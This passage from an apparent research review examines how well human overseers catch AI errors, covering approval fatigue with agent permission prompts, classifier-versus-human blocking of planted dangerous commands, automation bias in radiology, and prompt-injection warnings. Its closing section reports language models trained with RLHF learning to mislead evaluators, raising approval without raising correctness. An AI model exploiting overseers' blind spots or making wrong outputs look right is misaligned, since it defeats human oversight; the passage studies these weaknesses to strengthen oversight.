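An organisation may care less about an overseer's d′ than about how many cases people must review for the whole system to be reliable enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI agents that audited patients' records. One task was to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The study's rule accepts a verdict if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a clinician.

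The reliability of this arrangement is:

(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × accuracy of the reviewers)

The researchers used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold, aiming for the least review that would meet the target with a margin of five percentage points. They then tested the fixed threshold on another 375 cases. An agent passed only if its one-sided 95% lower confidence bound was at or above the target.

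Two agents had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% for GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. To pass at a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence better distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones. When one right and one wrong verdict are picked at random, the right one has the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). As a result, about 84% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that the rule accepted without review were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

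These figures measure the amount of review, not the ability of the reviewers. No clinicians reviewed the cases for the study. Instead, the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right about 90% of the cases they received, and calculated how far this rate could fall before an agent failed the test. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 needed them to be right 80.5% of the time. The cases an agent is unsure about may also be hard for people, so 90% could be optimistic.

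The assumption also limits how accurate the arrangement can be. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the accepted verdicts are less accurate than that, the arrangement cannot exceed 90% accuracy, however many cases are reviewed. If reviewers were right only 65% of the time, sending them every case would give worse results than using either agent alone.

The share of cases that people must review to meet a single target can also be misleading. Two other agents, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, had equal accuracy on the first set of cases, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to its errors. Yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. When an agent gives the same confidence for many cases, the organisation has few thresholds to choose from, and the nearest one for Qwen overshot the target by a wide margin. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels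 and could meet the target only if people reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents across a range of targets.

### What organisations report

Organisations can most easily report their arrangements for oversight and the volume of work. Langer and colleagues expect that some compliance tests will be checklists covering, for example, whether the overseer has received training, knows about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, and has a stop button. An organisation could truthfully tick every box even if its overseers catch almost no errors. Review software can log how many items people checked, how long they took, and how many they approved or overrode. Nobody seems to have systematically surveyed which of these figures organisations publish, so any account of common practice is tentative.

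Human reviewers' detection rate on known faults and their false alarm rate appear to be the measurements most often missing. Even the hospital-record study, which was meant to determine how much human review an agent needs, had to rely on an assumed figure for how good that review would be. Few organisations seem to report how their systems perform with and without oversight, a comparison proposed by experts at the 2025 seminar on oversight. Langer and colleagues, who reported on the seminar, also list overseers' knowledge and mental workload, the cost of oversight, and the time it takes to resolve a problem.

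Measuring what happens after an alarm is important because a detected error may go uncorrected. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed agent runs. A deviation was flagged in 31% of them, but no response fully removed the error. A typical response was a new plan that kept the mistaken belief behind the old one. The runs involved no human overseers, and an AI model did the annotation, so the figures illustrate the gap between detection and correction but don't measure how people respond.

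Better measures are probably rare in large part because they are expensive. Empirical tests need people who can design and interpret experiments, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat the tests, since a new version of the AI system or a change of staff could make the old result obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running an empirical test if the checklist gives no clear answer. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so high-risk uses probably need some direct testing either way.

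## Whether overseers pay attention

Vigilance decline, automation bias and approval fatigue can each cause an overseer to look directly at a fault without noticing it. They often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

Vigilance decline is the loss of attention during a long watch in which little happens. Psychologists began studying it during the Second World War, because radar operators missed more signals the longer they sat at their screens. Watching an AI agent's log scroll past for 45 minutes is much the same task.

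Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. It comes from trust rather than tiredness, so it can affect even an overseer's first decision of the day. When an agent asks permission to run a command, the overseer sees the agent's choice before forming a view, which makes this bias more likely. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more often when they see its answer first, an effect called anchoring.

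Approval fatigue sets in when people approve so many requests in a row that they "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts it. The overseer stays active but approves nearly every request, so clicking becomes a habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, connects this to earlier research on browser warnings, which found that repeated exposure can reduce attention.

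Experiments could in principle separate loss of vigilance, automation bias and approval fatigue. A rest should restore vigilance, hiding the agent's proposal until the overseer has made their own should reduce automation bias, and removing harmless requests should reduce approval fatigue. In ordinary work the three are hard to tell apart, because someone who has approved 200 commands has usually been working for hours and has seen the agent be right nearly every time.

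### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Probably the most direct evidence on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

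The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
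|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding a person therefore raises the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but requires someone to answer the prompts in 1,053 sessions.

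The person adds so little partly because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 it allowed, but they caught six. Perhaps those commands looked more harmless to both people and software.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could vigilance decline, because testers who had seen more prompts had also been working longer. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts,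 which could account for some of the decline.

The decline accounts for few of the misses, whatever caused it. If every tester had blocked commands at the early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, and 874 would still have got through. Testers were already missing most of these commands near the start of the session, before much fatigue could have built up. Some may have already had a habit of approving commands, trusted the agent, or not understood the command.

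### How far to trust the result

There are good reasons to expect people to do better in their own work. The testers had no project to lose and no customers to let down, and someone who suspects the environment is artificial may reasonably approve a command they would refuse in their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the command was supposed to be plainly dangerous. I expect the low stakes and artificial setting had the larger effect, but the experiment can't settle this.

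Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made the classifier the default. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which reduces this concern, but Anthropic chose the comparison. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if they pay more attention than the testers did.

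A bigger gap is that Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity. As an illustration, one can borrow a figure from ordinary use, where Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

That would be poor, compared with 2.5 for the invented checker in the previous section. But the two rates come from different groups, and some of the commands that users rejected should surely have been rejected, so 3% isn't really a false alarm rate. The estimate is also sensitive to that 3%. The testers' d′ would be about 1.2 if they rejected 1% of harmless prompts, and about 0.2 if they rejected 10%.

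Without a false alarm rate, we also can't tell what changed as the sessions went on. If a checker's d′ stays at 0.8 but the share of harmless prompts they reject falls from 4% to 0.7%, the share of dangerous prompts they catch falls from 17% to 5%. So the testers may have kept their limited ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones but become more willing to approve commands. In that case, giving them a reason to be suspicious might help more than giving them a rest.

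Evidence from real sessions supports the experiment's finding, but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. An AI model graded the harm. Users weren't randomly assigned to either mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

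### Single commands and whole plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. (An earlier Anthropic engineering post put the approval rate for permission prompts at roughly 93%.) Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, which may be true, but an approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

The contrast with plans is more informative, because the same population of users is evidently willing to say no. One explanation is that people can understand a plan, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent is going to do, while a permission prompt often shows only a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that products give users the most information when they approve plans and file edits, and the least when they approve single commands, which make up most of the requests.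 Even a short command can hide much of what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

Rejecting a plan is also useful more often than rejecting a command, since users may reject even a safe plan because they want a different approach. An overseer who finds something to change in two plans out of five has a reason to keep reading them, while one who finds a bad command once in 33 prompts, or far less often, learns that reading is mostly wasted effort. Users may also raise objections to the plan that they would otherwise have raised to the commands.

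This suggests that overseers should review larger and more meaningful units, but it doesn't show that reviewing plans catches more dangerous actions. A user may reject 39% of plans based on taste and still miss a harmful step in a plan they like. Researchers could test this by planting harmful steps in plans, as the experiment did with single commands.

A plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. In the case of Grigorev's deleted database, the danger arose when a state file changed during the work, which a plan approved at the start could not have shown. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reviewing related actions as a batch after the agent finishes a logical unit of work. This gives the overseer context, but it is safe only for actions that someone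 can still undo.

### Overseers who stop being asked

The 97% covers only the requests that users see, and many users have arranged to see fewer. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written their own rules to let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program to run, which in practice is nearly the same as allowing everything.

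Approval fatigue therefore weakens oversight when people stop reading prompts and when they switch them off. Switching them off seems to be common in accidents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). Better wording can't help users who never see the prompt. People chose to report these accidents, so the proportions may not hold generally.

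Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they automatically approve all actions in more of their sessions but also interrupt the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) The rise in automatic approval therefore does not show that users have given up on oversight. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

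That is plausible, and may be a sensible use of attention, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't report how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. Experienced users may also have longer turns, which would give them more time to interrupt, and those who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

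Moving from approval to interruption also means that overseers no longer have to click through hundreds of prompts, but have to notice trouble without being asked, which becomes harder as their vigilance declines. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch closely for that long, and they could miss a destructive command that takes only a moment to run.

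### When there is more to review

Overseers can also run short of attention simply because there is too much to look at. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product.)

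The average developer's output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because the company also had more active developers, the total grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

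| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No human review | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People did more reviewing in total and commented on more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Automated review made up for much of the missing human review, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

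A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues also found that, after the mandate, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers seem to have been rationing their attention rather than becoming inattentive.

The rationing caused no obvious damage. Merge rates stayed roughly stable, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures miss outages, defects that nobody has noticed yet, and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught problems that people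 no longer looked for. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, and developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Open-source projects show a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already reviewed less often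 than other people's before agentic tools came into use.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of the developers surveyed used AI to choose which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests. This can make a large workload manageable, but it can also introduce automation bias into the choice of what to review, because a reviewer who looks only at what the AI flags will miss whatever it missed.

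### Remedies that researchers have tested

Showing overseers fewer prompts is the obvious remedy for approval fatigue, and at least one controlled study has tested it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

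| How participants gave permission | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some harmless actions and left them the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| They wrote standing rules in advance | 10.9 | about 40% |

Showing people fewer prompts did not improve their decisions. The group for whom a model approved eight of the harmless actions spent about 12 seconds on each remaining prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that saw every prompt, but let slightly more of the unrequested actions through.

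The standing rules did worst. Participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. After statistical adjustment, the rules group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that group's. Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show which feature was responsible.

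This single-author preprint undermines the assumption that people who see fewer prompts will automatically use the attention this frees to catch more of the remaining problems. But it is not strong evidence against reducing prompts in general. Eighteen decisions may be too few to tire anyone, and cutting hundreds of prompts to a few dozen might work much better than cutting 18 to ten. A participant who approved a $12 insurance policy may also have been paying attention and wanted the insurance.

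Anthropic found in internal use that running an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work freely, cut permission prompts by 84%. A session with 50 prompts would then have eight. Anthropic did not report whether people caught more of the dangerous requests that remained. Even if they don't, the sandbox may be worth having because it limits the damage an agent can do whether or not anyone is watching.

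Interrupting overseers seems to help somewhat. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people whose AI agents were under attack, for instance through hidden instructions in a document. With a single warning at the start, fewer than one in ten people noticed anything odd. The share was about one in five with a constant reminder beside the agent's answers, and still only about one in four with an alert that stopped the work until the user acknowledged it. The paper reports its group sizes inconsistently, so these differences are approximate. The alert also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so it depends on something else detecting the problem first, and it would probably become less effective if it appeared often.

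Rotation and rest breaks have the least evidence behind them. Mitchell and colleagues propose both for people who oversee agents, along with splitting long tasks between several overseers and treating missed planted errors as a sign that someone needs a break. They don't test these proposals, and nobody else seems to have tested rotation on people who approve agents' actions. Rotation might well help with vigilance decline. But if the 1,053 testers are any guide, a fresh overseer catches only about one dangerous command in six, so an organisation that rotated its staff would still need to find out why they miss the rest.

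## Whether overseers can recognise what is wrong

An overseer can read every word of a request and still approve a disastrous command because they don't know what it does. Rest, fewer prompts and better warnings won't help that person much. They need to know what a correct output looks like, or be able to find out in the time they have. How much knowledge this takes depends on the task, and it can be far less than doing the work takes.

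### When checking is easier than doing

Suppose an AI system reports that the prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97. Someone looking for them by dividing by each prime in turn would succeed only on the 24th attempt. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't have to trust the system or know how it found the factors.

Suppose an AI system is asked whether a court would admit a witness's account of what somebody else told her, and it answers yes, citing an exception to the hearsay rule. A layperson can look up the exception and confirm that it exists. But to confirm the answer, they have to judge whether the facts meet the exception's conditions and whether some other rule excludes the statement, which is most of the work of answering the question from scratch. The citation may make this harder, because it leads them to look for material that supports the answer.

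*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if they don't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check, since people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as working out what a body of research implies. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, so a second opinion from another physicist would probably not have corrected the mistake.

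Approving an argument properly is harder than rejecting it, because one error is enough to reject it but every step must hold for it to be approved. If mistakes are independent, a checker who judges each step correctly 95% of the time will judge all the steps of a 13-step argument correctly only about half the time.

### What non-experts achieve with time to check

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) put people in roughly the position of the layperson with the hearsay question. They recruited 106 freelancers in the UK and gave them 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, an artificial language. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

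For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each answer was. They did this before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they were not allowed to use generative AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the AI's answer to that question.

The group with the research questions ended up with 73% of answers right and the other group with 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group beat the 75% that someone would have scored by accepting every answer unread. Together, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research, if everyone spent the full 20 minutes on every question.

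Researching the AI's answer also made participants more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some useful information, but it still misled them when the AI was wrong, which is when an overseer matters. One participant concluded that the AI must be correct after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

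That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that a search would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and for no right ones. Someone who searches and finds no contradiction should be 81% confident. Across all the wrong answers, however, average confidence should fall from 75% to about 57%, because it should drop to zero whenever a search finds a contradiction. In the experiment it rose, so participants seem to have given too much weight to searches that found nothing, or to details that happened to fit the answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. There were only 12 wrong answers, though, so a few especially misleading ones could have had a large effect.

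The research questions may have failed because they were not very good. Experts examined the questions that accompanied the 12 wrong answers and thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Every set contained at least one useful question, but a person who can't judge the answer probably can't tell which questions are useful either.

In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people talked to an AI model before answering. The model alone was right 75% of the time and the people who consulted it 69%. People who first read arguments for both answers reached 73%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reported in *Confirmation bias*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, that reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no clear advantage overall.

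Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple aids they tested, questions with two answers, and judges without expertise. They think experts might show less bias and stronger methods, such as debate, might do better. The result is fairly discouraging within those limits, since 20 minutes is much longer than most overseers get.

### How a team can beat an AI system without checking it

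In an influential 2022 experiment, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that ordinary people who discussed questions with a language model answered more accurately than either the people or the model alone. The questions came from two sets: MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which covers long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

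Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants' answers on MMLU tended to be worse when they had longer conversations with the model. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent no messages. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

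A person working with a model can score higher than the model without catching any of its errors on questions they couldn't already answer. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives them a score of 55%. A model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person uses their own knowledge where they have it and copies the model elsewhere, they score 82%, which is 12 points above the model. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the same strategy scores 97%, only two points above the model.

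The reanalysis can't show that participants did this, because hard questions may cause both longer conversations and more wrong answers. It also doesn't undermine half of the original result, the gains on QuALITY. The pattern didn't appear there, and participants couldn't have known the stories beforehand, so something else must have produced those gains.

### When people add to an AI system's performance

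Whether a person improves on an AI system seems to depend heavily on which of them is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly a difference in standard deviations and makes studies with different scores comparable.

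| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Whether people make better decisions with an AI system than without one is the weaker test because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people can pass it by always following a system that is more accurate than they are.

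Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the birds, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 images. With the hotel reviews, they changed four more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, since the studies in the meta-analysis also differ in many other ways.

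If the meta-analysis is right, letting staff overrule an AI system tends to lower accuracy when the system outperforms them, which is also when organisations have the strongest reason to use it. That would be a problem for oversight, although the meta-analysis did not weigh errors by their consequences, so lower accuracy need not mean more harm. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

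Newer work qualifies this last finding. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis to see whether participants had a chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty interval includes zero.

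This makes sense, because an explanation is useful only to someone who has learned what the AI's explanations look like when it is wrong. But the estimate for explanations with feedback comes from just 24 of the 370 results, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. Many overseers also get little feedback in ordinary work, since nobody may ever discover that an answer they approved was wrong. Testers could provide some feedback by planting errors and telling overseers afterwards which ones they had missed.

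Results in medicine are much the same. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for teams of clinicians and AI. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies found that AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

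People can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted group. The physicians who had access to it apparently couldn't tell when to believe it.

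### Experts and novices on the same task

The clearest comparison of overseers with different experience is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the suggestions for the next 40, 12 were wrong.

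| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced radiologists were less than three points apart when the software's suggestion was right, but almost 26 points apart when it was wrong. A hospital that assessed its staff only on cases the software got right would wrongly conclude that experience makes little difference.

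Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that inexperienced ones did, but they still gave the wrong category in most cases where the suggestion was wrong. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. If the rates in the table hold for the 40 mammograms that had a mix of right and wrong suggestions, the inexperienced group was right on about 62% of them and the very experienced group on about 71%. Copying every suggestion would have been right on 70%.

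Experts probably do better in practice than those figures suggest. Even when the suggestion was correct, radiologists departed from the reference category nearly a fifth of the time, so some of the apparent failures may be ordinary disagreement about a fine-grained scale. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, also notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real product. A real product would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, which would leave radiologists fewer errors to miss but might also lead them to trust each suggestion more.

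A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that extensive experience fully protected readers against one kind of software error. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without software that sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans with these false marks as unremarkable when working without the software, but only seven when using it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

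The two studies' results may differ because the advice was easier to check in one than in the other. A mark on a scan shows an expert where to look, and a very experienced reader can probably see that the vessel there is normal, whereas a suggested category gives them nothing specific to inspect. But with only 30 readings per group, the aneurysm study could have missed a moderate effect on the experts, and these results don't show how readers behave when the software overlooks a real aneurysm.

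*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below what people managed without AI. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors often kept their original diagnosis or moved to a worse one after a model gave a biased answer. Seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 6,000. But the doctors tended to rate the biased answers poorly, which suggests that they sensed a problem without knowing the right diagnosis.

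### Saying what the error is

Sensing that something is wrong is often not enough, since an overseer who can't identify the error may be unable to correct it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled long worked solutions and arguments in which experts had marked the errors. They then compared how often other experts and AI models could name the error in a flawed item:

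| Material | Experts | Best AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Sentences about US law | 59% | 82% |
| Sentences about surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments that judge a program correctly for the wrong reason | 26% | 40% |

The fields are not directly comparable because the medical exam figure comes from a single clinician and the surgery figure from a majority vote of three, which may explain much of the gap between 34% and 85%. Experts sometimes described the same error differently, and an AI model decided whether two descriptions matched, so a low score may partly reflect differences in wording. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

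The arguments in the last row reached the right verdict about the program but misidentified what was wrong with it, and experienced programmers named the flaw only about a quarter of the time. Recchia and colleagues found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in an argument when its conclusion was correct. An overseer who first checks an AI system's conclusion and finds it correct is therefore likely to approve the reasoning as well, even though the same reasoning could give a wrong answer on the next case.

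Expertise seems to help most when the expert can inspect the specific thing that might be wrong, as with the marked blood vessel, and less when the AI system supplies a judgement the expert would otherwise make. In a field where AI models are already better than experts, a single expert may catch fewer errors than another model would. Novices are still not a reasonable substitute for experts. Even inexperienced radiologists, who were qualified doctors, failed to catch about four in five wrong suggestions.

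### Errors that survive training on human approval

When developers train a model on human judgements, training will remove errors unevenly if the people judging notice some kinds more often than others, so the errors that overseers face will not be a random sample.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work, 70 obvious and 30 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 69 in total. If training then eliminates each kind of error at the same rate as reviewers catch it, 7 obvious errors and 24 subtle ones remain. The same reviewers, with the same skill, catch about 11 of these 31 errors when they check the new model's work, so their detection rate falls from 69% to 36%.

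The model in this example has improved, and fewer errors get past the reviewers (about 20, down from 31). The risk is that someone still relies on the old detection rate, or takes a lack of complaints as proof that the work is sound. If training also teaches the model to make wrong answers look right, the number of undetected errors can rise.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to have found this worse outcome. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' miss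 rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, went up in all three settings:

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward designed for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
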